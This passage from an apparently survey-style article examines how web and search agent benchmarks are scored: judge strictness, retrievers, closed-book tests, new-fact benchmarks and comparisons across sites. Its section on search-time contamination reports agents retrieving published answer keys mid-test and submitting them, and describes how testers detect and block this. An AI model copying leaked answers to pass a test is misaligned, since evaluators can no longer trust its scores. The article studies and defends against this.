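Agents' scores on the same tasks can also be harder to compare when they come from different judges, which may apply different standards. WebArena's original program used GPT-4 as a judge, and *WebChoreArena* uses GPT-4o. *Surfer 2* (2025), which introduces a web agent, reports WebArena results based on a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges.

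A benchmark score can depend on how strictly the judge treats borderline answers. In *ArcticSwarm*, Yoon, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a team of GPT-5 agents on BrowseComp and examined the 335 answers that the official judge, GPT-4.1, had marked wrong. They classed 30 as near misses, such as a different spelling, a percentage within 10% of the reference or a year no more than five years off, and attributed most of these to the judge's strictness. Accepting all 30 would have raised the score from 73.6% to about 76%. This is an upper limit on the effect of strictness, since an answer that is five years off is usually wrong.

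## Experiments that remove the search tool, the evidence or the live web

Even with correct reference answers and a reliable judge, a score doesn't show how an agent got its answers. One agent may beat another because it searches better, has a better search engine, or already knew more of the answers. Several teams have tried to separate these causes by removing the live web, the search tool or the supporting documents and measuring how the score changes.

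### A web of 100,195 documents

BrowseComp-Plus replaces the live web with a fixed corpus of 100,195 documents. It uses the 830 inverted questions from BrowseComp for which students had confirmed supporting pages. On average, the corpus contains 6.1 supporting pages per question, of which 2.9 contain the final answer.

Chen and colleagues added distracting pages to the corpus because searching it would otherwise be too easy. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, and the team collected up to 100 Google results for each simpler question. This produced an average of 76 distracting pages per original question. Because the searches used clues from the original question, a distracting page may fit one or two of them and suggest a wrong answer.

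An agent searches the corpus through a retriever, a program that picks the documents to show for each query. Chen and colleagues compared several. BM25, an old, simple retriever, finds documents that contain the query's words and gives rare words more weight. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a neural network that compares meanings, so it can match a query to a page that uses different words. With either retriever, the agent saw roughly the first 400 words of five documents per search.

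| Model (2025) | Score with BM25 | Score with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 14.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 20.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 |

Only the retriever differs between the two scores in each row. Changing the retriever changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than Claude Opus 4 with BM25 but lower with the other retriever.

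This is a problem for scores from the live web, where agents usually rely on commercial search services. Outsiders can't see how these services rank pages or whether the rankings have changed since the last test. If two companies' agents use different services, part of the gap between their BrowseComp scores may come from the services, and the gaps among the top scores are only a point or two. No fixed correction would help, because the gain from a better retriever ranged from 10 to 21 points. But two good commercial services probably differ less than these two retrievers. When Chen and colleagues used each full question as a single query, BM25's top five results included 1.2% of the supporting pages, compared with 14.5% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

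Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting pages at once instead of a retriever. It answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, against 14.6% when it had to search with BM25. People checked the questions it missed and found that the pages supported the answers. So these questions are hard almost entirely because the right pages are hard to find, as BrowseComp's designers intended.

The way a tool presents its results also matters. GPT-4.1's score rose from 35.4% to 43.6% when it could open whole documents. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) replaced the retriever with ordinary command-line tools for searching and reading files, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on the same corpus rose from 69.0% to 80.0%. Scores also vary with the harness, the software that runs a model's searches and controls how much of each result the model sees. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham et al.,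 2026) tested GPT-5.4 with three harnesses that searched the same index, and the scores were 84.7%, 91.4% and 94.9%. A fixed corpus therefore makes a score reproducible only if the tester also reports the retriever and the harness.

### Larger corpora

About 5% of the documents in BrowseComp-Plus contain evidence for at least one of its questions, a far larger share than on the real web. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* objects that developers can tune an agent to such a small collection, and that using one mostly removes the hardest part of searching, telling the right page from millions of plausible ones.

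Chen and colleagues tested whether corpus size matters by adding educational web pages until it held 9.8 million documents, almost a hundred times as many as before. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, a small model, fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the Qwen3-Embedding-8B retriever and rose slightly with BM25. A second small model showed the same pattern, and the team concluded that the original corpus was large enough for comparing agents. But both models failed about nine questions in ten and made fewer than two searches per question, so the test gives little information about strong agents, which are expensive to test. In *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search*, Zhuang, Ni and colleagues (2026) enlarged the corpus to a million documents but could afford to run only 100 of the questions.

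Two later benchmarks use existing document collections, not ones built for their questions. BrowseComp-Wikipedia has 232 BrowseComp questions that can be answered from English Wikipedia alone. The other uses ClimbMix, 553 million web documents that NVIDIA prepared for training language models. In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents split each BrowseComp-Plus question into separate facts and search ClimbMix for each one. Other agents searched for rival answers, and one of the researchers reviewed the results. The first release, in August 2026, had 57 questions. The October release has 80, fewer than a tenth of the original 830, and the team had to change the wording, the clues or the answer in 43 of them.

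Vuong and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with their own harness on all three corpora.

| Corpus | Documents | Questions | Supporting documents per question | GPT-5.4's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 100,195 | 830 | 6.1 | 94.9% |
| BrowseComp-Wikipedia | 6.1 million | 232 | 1.7 | 51.3% |
| ClimbMix, first release | 553 million | 57 | 117 | 68.4% |

The largest corpus wasn't the hardest. The questions differ, and 57 is a small number, but the fourth column suggests another reason. Wikipedia usually describes a fact on one or two pages, while a general web collection repeats it on many, so an agent has more chances to find it there. The number of documents alone is therefore a poor guide to how closely a corpus resembles the web.

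A fixed corpus can also come in several versions. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* describes an index of 25.6 million Wikipedia documents, but Vuong and colleagues built theirs from a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, and it has 6.1 million. The two teams also scored different things. The original test measures whether the right page is among the first 1, 10 or 100 pages found, while Vuong and colleagues mainly scored the final answer.

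### Taking search away

A closed-book test removes all search tools, so the agent must answer from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models this way on BrowseComp questions and counted a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. Scores ranged from 20.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 44.5% for MiniMax M2.5. On the Chinese benchmark, BrowseComp-ZH, Kimi K2.6 reached 62.0%.

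Four attempts give a model four guesses, and the instructions told it to make its "best educated guess" when unsure. If MiniMax M2.5 had the same chance p of answering every question on each attempt, then

1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.445, so p = 0.137.

If it instead knew 44.5% of the answers for certain and none of the others, a single attempt would also score 44.5%. Its average score on one attempt must therefore be between 14% and 44.5%.

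MiniMax M2.5 is an outlier, again scoring 44.5% on the BrowseComp-Plus questions while five other models scored between 19.7% and 25.5%. It is the smallest open model that Fan and colleagues tested, so broader general knowledge probably doesn't explain its lead. Its training data may have included the questions or their answers, but the scores can't show that. *REDSearcher* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that some strong models did fairly well without tools, and leaves open whether the cause was general knowledge or overlap with the benchmark.

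Other models answer far fewer questions from memory. Vuong and colleagues tested Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B, a small model trained specifically to do research, on BrowseComp-Plus. It answered 4.6% of the questions without tools and 80.1% with their harness, so search accounted for nearly all of its score.

Among newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 42 of the 80 ClimbMix questions (52.5%) from memory in a single attempt and 68 (85.0%) with search. Together, the two scores allow a fairer estimate of how well it searches. At most 42 of its 68 correct answers with search can be to questions it had already answered from memory, so it must have found answers to at least 26 of the 38 it had missed. That gives a minimum of 68%, well below the headline score of 85.0%.

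The closed-book score of 52.5% is probably higher than GPT-6.1 Sol would get on BrowseComp as a whole. A question entered this set only if every fact needed to answer it appeared in a collection made for training language models, and a model is more likely to have learned such facts. The model answered 42 of the 80 questions correctly, but Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues had left only 37 unchanged, so memorized questions can't explain the whole score.

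### Leaving search but removing the evidence

Fan and colleagues then let the models search BrowseComp-Plus with all the supporting documents removed. The agents could issue queries as usual, but they could retrieve only irrelevant and distracting pages.

| Model | Closed-book | Search with the evidence removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
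| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with a useless search tool than with none. This result holds without the outlier, MiniMax M2.5, as the averages would then be 22.5% with no search tool and 5.8% with a useless one.

Fan and colleagues conclude that agents mostly use the web to confirm what they already know. On this account, an agent thinks of a likely answer, then looks for a page that supports it. If no such page exists, the search goes wrong. Fan and colleagues call this intrinsic knowledge dependence.

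The experiment supports only part of that conclusion. It shows that fruitless searching makes models abandon or fail to reach answers they could have given from memory. But a model that relied mainly on memory should have kept those answers and scored near the closed-book level. The large drop means that the search results, or the lack of useful ones, strongly influenced the models' final answers.

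Differences in the instructions could explain some of the drop. In the closed-book test, the models had to give their best guess. In the search test, most had instructions to cross-check information from credible sources and avoid unsupported speculation. A model following these instructions might hold back a correct guess because it found no supporting evidence. Many users would want it to do so. The scores count only correct answers, so declining to answer scores the same as answering incorrectly.

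The distracting pages are another likely cause. They came from searches for the questions' clues, and with the real evidence removed, the best match an agent can find is always wrong. Even an agent that judges pages sensibly could prefer a documented candidate that fits most of the clues to one it only half remembers. These pages may also reduce the benefit of having four attempts, because repeated searches of the same corpus may lead to the same wrong page, whereas guesses from memory can differ each time.

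A further experiment could separate these explanations. The tester would run the search twice with the same instructions, once with the distracting pages and once with only irrelevant ones. If scores recovered without the distracting pages, misleading pages would be the main cause. If scores recovered when the instructions allowed a guess, the models would have known the answers and withheld them.

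Fan and colleagues offer more direct evidence from the trajectories, where they traced the key information in each query to its first appearance. For every model they analyzed, more than half of the queries used information that came from the model's own reasoning rather than from a page, and the share rose above 60% later in the search. But a careful person given an inverted question, such as identifying a film from four clues, would also think of candidates and check them without knowing which is right. Queries that name the correct answer before any page has mentioned it would be better evidence of confirmation.

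They also found that the models used a supporting document within three rounds of retrieving it only 25% to 32% of the time. This is a weakness in the models, though the search tools may also contribute to it. Li and colleagues found that their command-line tools often outperformed the ordinary retriever even when it had returned the right documents, because the agent could search within a document for the exact passage it needed. Models also use evidence well when they are given it directly. GPT-6.1 Sol missed 34 of the 423 questions in the full ClimbMix suite, which draws on four benchmarks, but answered 32 of those 34 correctly once it had the supporting documents.

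Together, the experiments establish that a BrowseComp score reflects both memory and search, in proportions that vary widely between models. There is much weaker support for the claim that agents *mostly* confirm what they already know. That claim can't be true of Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B in any simple sense, although a model may recognize an answer on a page even if it couldn't have recalled that answer unaided.

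### Questions about recent but settled facts

Fan and colleagues built LiveBrowseComp to reduce the role of memory. Its 335 handwritten questions depend on facts too new and too obscure for the models to have learned. The researchers started from six databases that constantly add new records on news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes.

The team first discarded any event whose main facts someone could have worked out from information more than 90 days old. They then removed well-known events, because a model may learn about major news within days through updates after its main training. Among films, for example, they favoured those with few votes and no box-office revenue. This filtering cut 459,000 news articles to about 1,000.

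A stability filter removes facts that are still changing, such as a film's total revenue, a league table or a position in the music charts. One record that passed was for an eight-minute documentary released in March 2026, whose title and director won't change. The filter required answers to hold only for the 90-day window, and some recent facts can still change even if they look settled. For example, one question depends on a 0.7-point difference between the severity scores of two software vulnerabilities, and security databases sometimes revise such scores.

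Each question needs at least one clue from the past 90 days, but the answer can be old. In the vulnerability question, the first flaw dates from 2026, and the solver must use its score to identify an older flaw in an email marketing tool. The answer is the older flaw's year, 2020. To confirm that a question depended on new information, reviewers looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and dropped the question if they found replacements for all of them.

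For the uniqueness check, four models with search tools each attempted every question eight times, which gave up to 32 answers per question. Reviewers compared each answer with every clue and removed the question if any alternative fit. As with BrowseComp-ZH, this check finds only the alternatives that the models produce. Three other people tried each question, and the team dropped it if any of them solved it within 30 minutes.

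### Scores on the new questions

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% (MiniMax M2.5) and 43.2% (GPT-5.4), averaged over four attempts. Each scored 13.8 to 35.8 points lower than it did on BrowseComp.

To check whether the new questions were simply harder, Fan and colleagues had people who hadn't written any of them try both benchmarks. They solved 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, and took about the same time on each. This is the best evidence that memory, rather than difficulty, explains much of the models' drop. Some of the drop may have other causes. A person can open a page that an agent's page reader can't load, and such failures may be more common on obscure new sites. BrowseComp's answers have also leaked onto the web, where an agent can find them during a test.

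Models with higher closed-book scores tended to lose more points, but the relationship was weak, which suggests that memory is not the whole explanation. MiniMax M2.5 had by far the highest closed-book score and lost 32.4 points, while Kimi K2.5 had the lowest of the six and lost 30.1.

Fan and colleagues also compared how the benchmarks rank the models, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH but 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp. They take this as a sign that scores on older questions are a poor guide to searching ability.

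That difference depends on one model. Recalculating from the published scores gives correlations of 0.87 with BrowseComp-ZH and 0.77 with LiveBrowseComp, close to the reported values. Without DeepSeek v3.2, the first stays at about 0.86 and the second rises to 0.92. DeepSeek v3.2 came last on BrowseComp and sixth on LiveBrowseComp. Its BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH scores are also identical to those another team copied from published reports, which suggests they came from a different setup. The drop in scores is therefore much better established than the change in rankings.

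The other team, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBrowseComp*, had AI agents write 800 questions whose answers depend on facts from 2026.

| | LiveBrowseComp | EvoBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 335 in English | 400 in English, 400 in Chinese |
| Writers | People | AI agents |
| Best score with search | 43.2% | 46.2% (English) |
| Best closed-book score | Under 2% | 9.0% (English), 14.0% (Chinese) |
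| Solved by people | 31% | 22% |

The results are broadly similar, but writing the questions by machine seems to have lowered their quality somewhat. When people checked 400 of the questions against the evidence, 87.8% passed every test. The uniqueness check was also looser than LiveBrowseComp's. It removed a question only if more than 80% of 18 attempts agreed on the same wrong answer, while LiveBrowseComp removed a question if it had even one other valid answer.

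Questions that no model can answer from memory are a cleaner test of search, but the scores still depend on how much searching the tester allows. Wang and colleagues allowed 40 tool calls per question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 34.5% in English when set to think hard and 16.5% when set to think as hard as possible. At the higher setting, it exceeded the limit on three-quarters of the questions.

### How recent facts grow old

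The longer a fact stays the same, the more time later models have to learn it. For example, HotpotQA is a set of questions from 2018 based on Wikipedia. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 89.7% of the 204 HotpotQA questions in the ClimbMix suite from memory and 94.6% with search, so the set is now of very little use for testing search.

Recent facts avoid this problem only for a while. Fan and colleagues published LiveBrowseComp in May 2026, so by December all its facts were more than six months old. A model trained on web pages from that summer could have learned them, so its high score wouldn't mean the same as one from May. The team keeps archived versions so that others can repeat the test, but each gradually becomes an ordinary set of old questions.

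Replacing the questions keeps them new, but it makes scores from different editions hard to compare, as FreshQA's changing answers do. The tester can rerun the old agent on the new edition if the agent's developer still offers it. New questions are also difficult to combine with a fixed corpus. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues point out that a corpus can't contain evidence for facts that appeared after it was collected. Each edition would therefore need its own frozen set of documents.

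New editions also take a lot of labor or computing. LiveBrowseComp needs writers and several reviewers for every question. EvoBrowseComp needs no human writers, but producing its 800 questions took about 40,000 GPU hours, and Wang and colleagues plan to update it only once a year.

A closed-book test at each update can show which questions have grown too old. Wang and colleagues plan to give every question to the strongest models available at the time, without tools, and remove the questions that most of these models answer correctly. But a question that only one or two models have learned will stay in the benchmark and give those models an advantage. Testers could avoid this by publishing each model's closed-book result for every question, so that readers can compare two agents on the questions that neither could answer from memory.

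## Transcript reviews: agents that find the published answers

Asking about recent facts keeps an agent from answering from memory, but an agent searching the live web may still find the test's questions and answers posted online. Researchers call this search-time contamination. A copied answer matches the reference answer just as well as one the agent worked out, so testers have to review the agent's trajectory to see which pages it opened and what it did next.

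### Why short, fixed answers leak

The properties that make an answer easy to score also make it easy to leak. A short answer fits into one line of a dataset or a paper's appendix, and an agent that finds it only has to repeat it. A stable answer, such as the title of a poem, stays correct for as long as anyone uses the question, whereas a leaked fare from Seattle to Boston would be out of date within hours. Copies of inverted questions are also easy to recognize. Hardly any page mentions an actor from Tennessee, a Caribbean immigrant and a father in law enforcement together unless it copies the BrowseComp question. Tasks on self-hosted sites are less vulnerable to leaks, because an agent that has read the expected result of a WebArena forum task must still write the post.

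Training contamination happens before the test, when a model is trained on answers that it later recalls. A closed-book test can expose that, but not answers that the agent finds only with a search tool. Because the agent finds those answers during the test, search-time contamination can affect even a model whose training ended before anyone wrote the benchmark. It does leave a record, because the trajectory lists the pages the agent retrieved.

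### Scale AI's count

The first measurements came from Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI models. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) ran three Perplexity search agents on SimpleQA, Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-level questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They flagged a question if the agent retrieved a page from Hugging Face, where researchers share datasets, and the page's address contained the benchmark's name.

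The agents retrieved such pages for about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1.0% to 1.2% in SimpleQA and 1.9% to 4.2% in GPQA. In one run, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in a posted copy of the exam, and submitted the posted one.

When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the flagged questions, accuracy on them fell by about 15 points. The flagged questions made up only 3.4% of the total, so that drop would change the overall score by about half a point. Leaks of this size could not by themselves have produced the 2.2-point gap between two OpenAI models on Humanity's Last Exam, which Han and colleagues cite to argue that even 3% contamination can decide a ranking on a hard benchmark.

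The true rates could be higher, because the method misses copies on other websites. When the researchers also had the search tool ignore pages dated after each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell again. This may be because the agents lost access to later copies and discussions of the questions, or because they lost useful new pages. The rates also depend on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

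### Three levels of leakage in medical questions

A page's address doesn't show whether the agent saw the answer. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore separated three levels of leakage. They tested an open agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on 6,803 questions from six medical benchmarks, many of which come from exams that students discuss online.

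| Level | What the agent retrieves | How the researchers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | Search results that point to the benchmark or to an exam site | Software compares each address with a list of patterns |
| Question context | A page with the question's wording or source passage, but not the answer | Software measures the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share |
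| Explicit answer | A page with both the question and its answer | A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, checks for both |

People checked the third detector on two of the benchmarks. On MedQA, 95% of the leaks it flagged were real (its precision). On part of Medbullets, its precision was 100%, and it flagged 83.3% of the leaks people found (its recall). The detector flagged only ten leaks in all of Medbullets, so people can have found at most twelve, which makes the recall figure uncertain. The first detector is much cruder because its patterns include the words "question" and "test", which also appear in the addresses of many harmless pages.

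The second level doesn't apply well to web agents. Finding the article a question came from may be a shortcut on an exam meant to test reasoning, but it is the task when a BrowseComp question is meant to test searching. A definition that fits both cases comes from a late-2025 review by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) of its own agent tests, which defines "solution contamination" as solving a task with information that goes beyond what the tester intended and what would be available in the real setting. A person with an ordinary question can find source articles on the web, but not an answer key.

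### Where the 4% comes from

Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%. That number appears to come from comparing the agent's score on all 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam with its score on the 77 whose search results included no suspicious web addresses. The table makes the same comparison for every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer leaked | Score, all questions | Score, no suspicious address | Difference in points |
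|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 87.3% | 90.2% | −2.9 |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 7.7% | 94.9% | 94.2% | +0.6 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 76.2% | 74.4% | +1.8 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 91.3% | 92.8% | −1.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (part) | 149 | 2.0% | 24.8% | 20.8% | +4.1 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 40.6% | 37.6% | +3.0 |

If the differences measured inflation, leaks would have lowered the score on MedMCQA, where almost a quarter of the answers leaked. The comparison works only if the flagged questions are as hard as the others, as Wang and colleagues assume. This is doubtful because a hard question may take more searches, giving the agent more chances to come across a suspicious address, and well-known exam questions may be both easier and more widely copied.

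The 4% difference is weak evidence. The agent saw the answers to only three of the 149 questions and got all three right. Counting those three as wrong would lower its score by two points, so explicit leaks can explain at most half of the difference. With so few questions, chance could explain all of it.

The trajectories give better evidence that agents copy leaked answers. On MedMCQA, the agent's provisional answer was right 19% of the time at the turn when it retrieved a leaked answer, and 79% of the time one turn later. The jump is somewhat exaggerated because turns without a provisional answer count as wrong, but both figures come from the same agent on the same questions.

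Frequent leakage may inflate scores only slightly. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks are unlikely to have added more than two points.

### BrowseComp with the leaks blocked

Scores on BrowseComp can be inflated more, since most agents can't answer most of its questions without searching. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) ran five open-weight agents (agents whose models anyone can download) on the benchmark. Software flagged runs that tried to reach benchmark material, and a language model checked whether the retrieved content matched the question. In some runs, the agent retrieved the reference answers directly, though the paper describes such access as incidental. The researchers then blocked the leaks and scored the agents again.

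| Agent | Runs that tried to reach benchmark material | Score before blocking | Score after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 71.3% | 70.8% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 70.2% | 69.6% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 68.6% | 65.9% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 63.4% | 58.3% |

This comparison doesn't require assuming equal difficulty, because each agent faced the same questions twice. The percentages imply that Agents-A1 was correct in 130 of its 142 flagged runs before the blocking, but in only 66 after it. Apodex-mini's 42 flagged runs yielded 34 correct answers before and 32 after, a difference that chance could explain. Some of the losses may also come from blocking useful pages, since the filter covers code repositories on GitHub as well as datasets.

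The five agents stayed in the same order after the correction, but Agents-A1 fell behind a sixth, Glasseeker-9B, which Pang and colleagues built themselves. Glasseeker-9B scored 61.6% with the leaks blocked, more than three points ahead of Agents-A1. The team had an interest in that result, but Agents-A1's five-point fall is too large to dismiss.

Anthropic's corrections to its own BrowseComp scores were much smaller. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records that in March, a month after the model's release, an improved detection system found cases the original system had missed, in which the model reached solutions by unintended means.

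| Setup | Runs flagged | What Anthropic did | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single agent | 3 | Marked all three wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Team of agents | 11 | Blocked the leaks and ran the problems again | 86.81% | 86.57% |

Both scores fell by 0.24 points, or three questions out of 1,266, but the two methods measure different things. Opus 4.6 still answered 8 of the team's 11 flagged problems correctly once the leaks were gone. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the team's score by 0.87 points, mostly for answers it could find properly. The single agent may also have been able to find some of its three answers properly, so its correction is probably a little too harsh. Chance alone could move such a score by two points, far more than either correction. However, Anthropic rechecked only the best of its single-agent setups, and the improved system may have missed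 leaks too.

### Ways to keep answers out of reach

The easiest defence is to block the websites that host the answers. The agent can still use almost all of the live web, so the test loses little realism. But a blocklist covers only known leaks, and copies of the answers turn up in papers, on blogs and on exam sites. Anthropic had to extend its list after finding the 11 flagged runs. Filtering by date is no more reliable, because it depends on websites dating their pages correctly. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, recommend stronger safeguards or dated, frozen copies of the web for tests meant to exclude later information.

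Encrypting the published answers keeps their text out of search engines. But every tester must be able to decrypt them, and one tester who posts a readable copy undoes the protection. Requiring people to register before downloading has the same weakness. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA already required registration, and Han and colleagues found the answers in copies that other people had posted. Some of those people had removed the canary string, a marker that helps AI developers keep a test out of their training data. Han and colleagues also expect that more capable agents may get past simple encryption.

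Private questions have no public copies unless somebody leaks them, but outsiders can't check the reference answers. Zhao and colleagues could find ten faulty questions in their sample only because they had access to BrowseComp's questions and answers. New questions are a partial substitute, but they don't stay private if the team publishes them. *LiveBrowseComp* is on Hugging Face, so the age of its facts doesn't prevent an agent from finding a copy during a test.

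A fixed corpus gives the strongest protection, as long as the agent has no other route to the web, but it is also the least realistic option. Before the test, the tester can search every document for the text of the questions and remove any copies, which nobody can do for the live web. A restricted collection can still leak answers if it isn't checked. Valyu Deep Research, an agent that relies partly on curated medical sources, leaked no answers on the 100 MedQA questions. But when Wang and colleagues gave it questions derived from articles in PubMed, a medical database it searches, they found leaks in more than half.

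Reading the trajectories is the only way to learn what happened on the live web, but there are usually too many to read by hand. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends having several language models flag suspicious runs for people to check. CAISI found that the models did better when they were given the intended solution and examples of what to flag and what to ignore. It started with models that flagged too much, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but won't see a run that no model flagged. CAISI warns that its reviews may still have missed cases.

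For its tests on Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked some sites and also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review every transcript. People then checked the transcripts it flagged. An improved version of the system later detected three more cases of agents finding published answers, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

Outsiders often can't do this kind of review. For the commercial agents, Wang and colleagues had only the final answers, summaries and addresses of visited pages, so they couldn't see what the agents had searched for. Publishing full trajectories would help, but it may leak the benchmark. Han and colleagues warn that shared search logs can spread test data, yet they published their own complete logs so that others could check the results. As a compromise, CAISI suggests publishing the transcripts for a representative part of the benchmark and keeping the rest private. It also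 suggests giving out detailed solutions only on request.

### Why each run needs its own record

In these studies, the rate of search-time contamination varied widely between agents answering the same questions. On BrowseComp, it ranged from 2.1% to 11.2% among Pang and colleagues' five agents. On the 100 MedQA questions, it was 60% for Gemini Deep Research, 9% for Step Deep Research and zero for Valyu. A benchmark's makers therefore can't measure and publish a single contamination rate for it, because the rate depends on the agent.

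Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) make this argument in general form in *Benchmark Contamination*. They distinguish five ways information about an answer can reach a model. Four occur through training, where the model may have seen the question itself, the documents behind it, a later report of the outcome, or many questions of the same pattern. Keeping the questions private prevents only the first of these. The fifth is finding the answer during the test. In principle, a benchmark's makers can assess the first four once, by comparing the questions with a model's training data. The fifth depends on the model, the harness and what was online that day, so only the people who ran the test can tell whether a particular run was contaminated.

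Angulo and colleagues conclude that the record has to accompany the score, not the benchmark. Their form has four fields, which cover results for subgroups of questions, the harness and number of attempts, the protection against each of the five routes, and whether others can generate new questions by the same method. For each route, the tester enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". For the fifth, the tester also states whether the agent had network access and whether anyone reviewed the transcripts. Telling the agent not to look for answers doesn't count as a control, because the result would then depend on the tested system obeying. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) proposes a similar card for each tested setup, listing the possible leaks, the evidence for them and what remains unknown.

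Few testers report anything like this. Angulo and colleagues asked two outside readers to code system cards, benchmark papers and independent test reports. Of the 21 documents where the model could have obtained answers during the test, only one fully described the protection against it. The exact share is uncertain because the readers agreed on this item only 55% of the time, and many of their disagreements were about whether it applied at all. The form also relies on testers to report honestly. It makes a missing transcript review easy to notice but can't show that a review was thorough.

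The argument is strongest for the live web. A new copy of the questions may appear there the day after a clean run, so a tester who repeats the run has to review the trajectories again. With a fixed corpus, one check covers every later run on the same documents, provided the tester has removed every copy of the questions and the agent can reach nothing else.

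## Comparing scores from live sites, copies and short-answer questions

Even a clean, fully documented score measures performance only on the benchmark's tasks. Someone who wants an agent to book flights or fill in forms needs to know whether success on easily scored tasks predicts success at that kind of work. The evidence comes from comparing agents' scores in different settings, and most of it is indirect.

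### From 89% to 30%

The best-known comparison is between WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, which both use live websites. The developers of Browser Use reported that it scored 89% on WebVoyager. In 2025, Xue and colleagues ran the same agent on Online-Mind2Web, and human graders gave it 30.0%. Awadallah and colleagues report scores on both benchmarks for Fara1.5-9B, a small Microsoft agent from 2026, and Pham-Dinh and colleagues do the same for their own agent.

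| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 89% | 30.0% |
| Operator | 87% | 61.3% |
| Fara1.5-9B | 86.6% | 63.4% |
| Pham-Dinh and colleagues' agent, reduced task sets | 69.2% | 26.1% |

The first three agents score within 2.4 points of one another on WebVoyager but differ by up to 33 points on Online-Mind2Web, so a WebVoyager score near 90% was a very poor guide to how an agent would do on a wider range of sites. The best agents have since improved on Online-Mind2Web too. By mid-2026, an agent that Awadallah and colleagues built on GPT-5.4 reached 83%, according to an LLM judge.

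### Tasks, grading and sites

Xue and colleagues built a simple agent to see how much the choice of tasks matters. It writes a Google query, opens a result and looks for the answer there, without operating the website. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, it solved nearly half of the easy tasks, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones. With samples this small, the 29-point gap could be off by about 13 points either way, but it is too large to be due to chance.

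The rules also differed. Xue and colleagues told the six agents in their main test not to use Google, while WebVoyager lets an agent leave the starting site if it gets stuck. Losing this shortcut may explain some of the fall from 89% to 30%. The ban makes the score a better measure of how well an agent operates websites, but many users wouldn't care how the agent found the answer.

Grading also explains some of the difference between scores. WebVoyager's judge, using GPT-4o, matched human judgments on only 71.3% of Browser Use's Online-Mind2Web runs. Even with the improved WebJudge, the measured success rate for those runs was 40.1% using GPT-4o and 26.0% using o4-mini, compared with 30.0% when people graded them.

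Operator scored 87% on WebVoyager, 68.6% on a stricter version by Akkil and colleagues that uses much the same websites, and 61.3% on Online-Mind2Web. If the agent didn't change between the tests, about 18 of the 26 points between the highest and lowest scores were lost on much the same websites. Replacing easy tasks probably accounts for some of that drop. Akkil and colleagues found that about 15% of the original tasks hardly needed a web agent, such as finding the men's 100-metre world record. The choice of sites also matters, since Operator completed every task on Apple's site and 35% of those on Booking.com.

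Blocked sites explain much less of the gap. Xue and colleagues left out sites with strong bot protection, and the table from Pham-Dinh and colleagues excludes the sites that blocked their agent most, yet the 43-point gap between their two scores remained.

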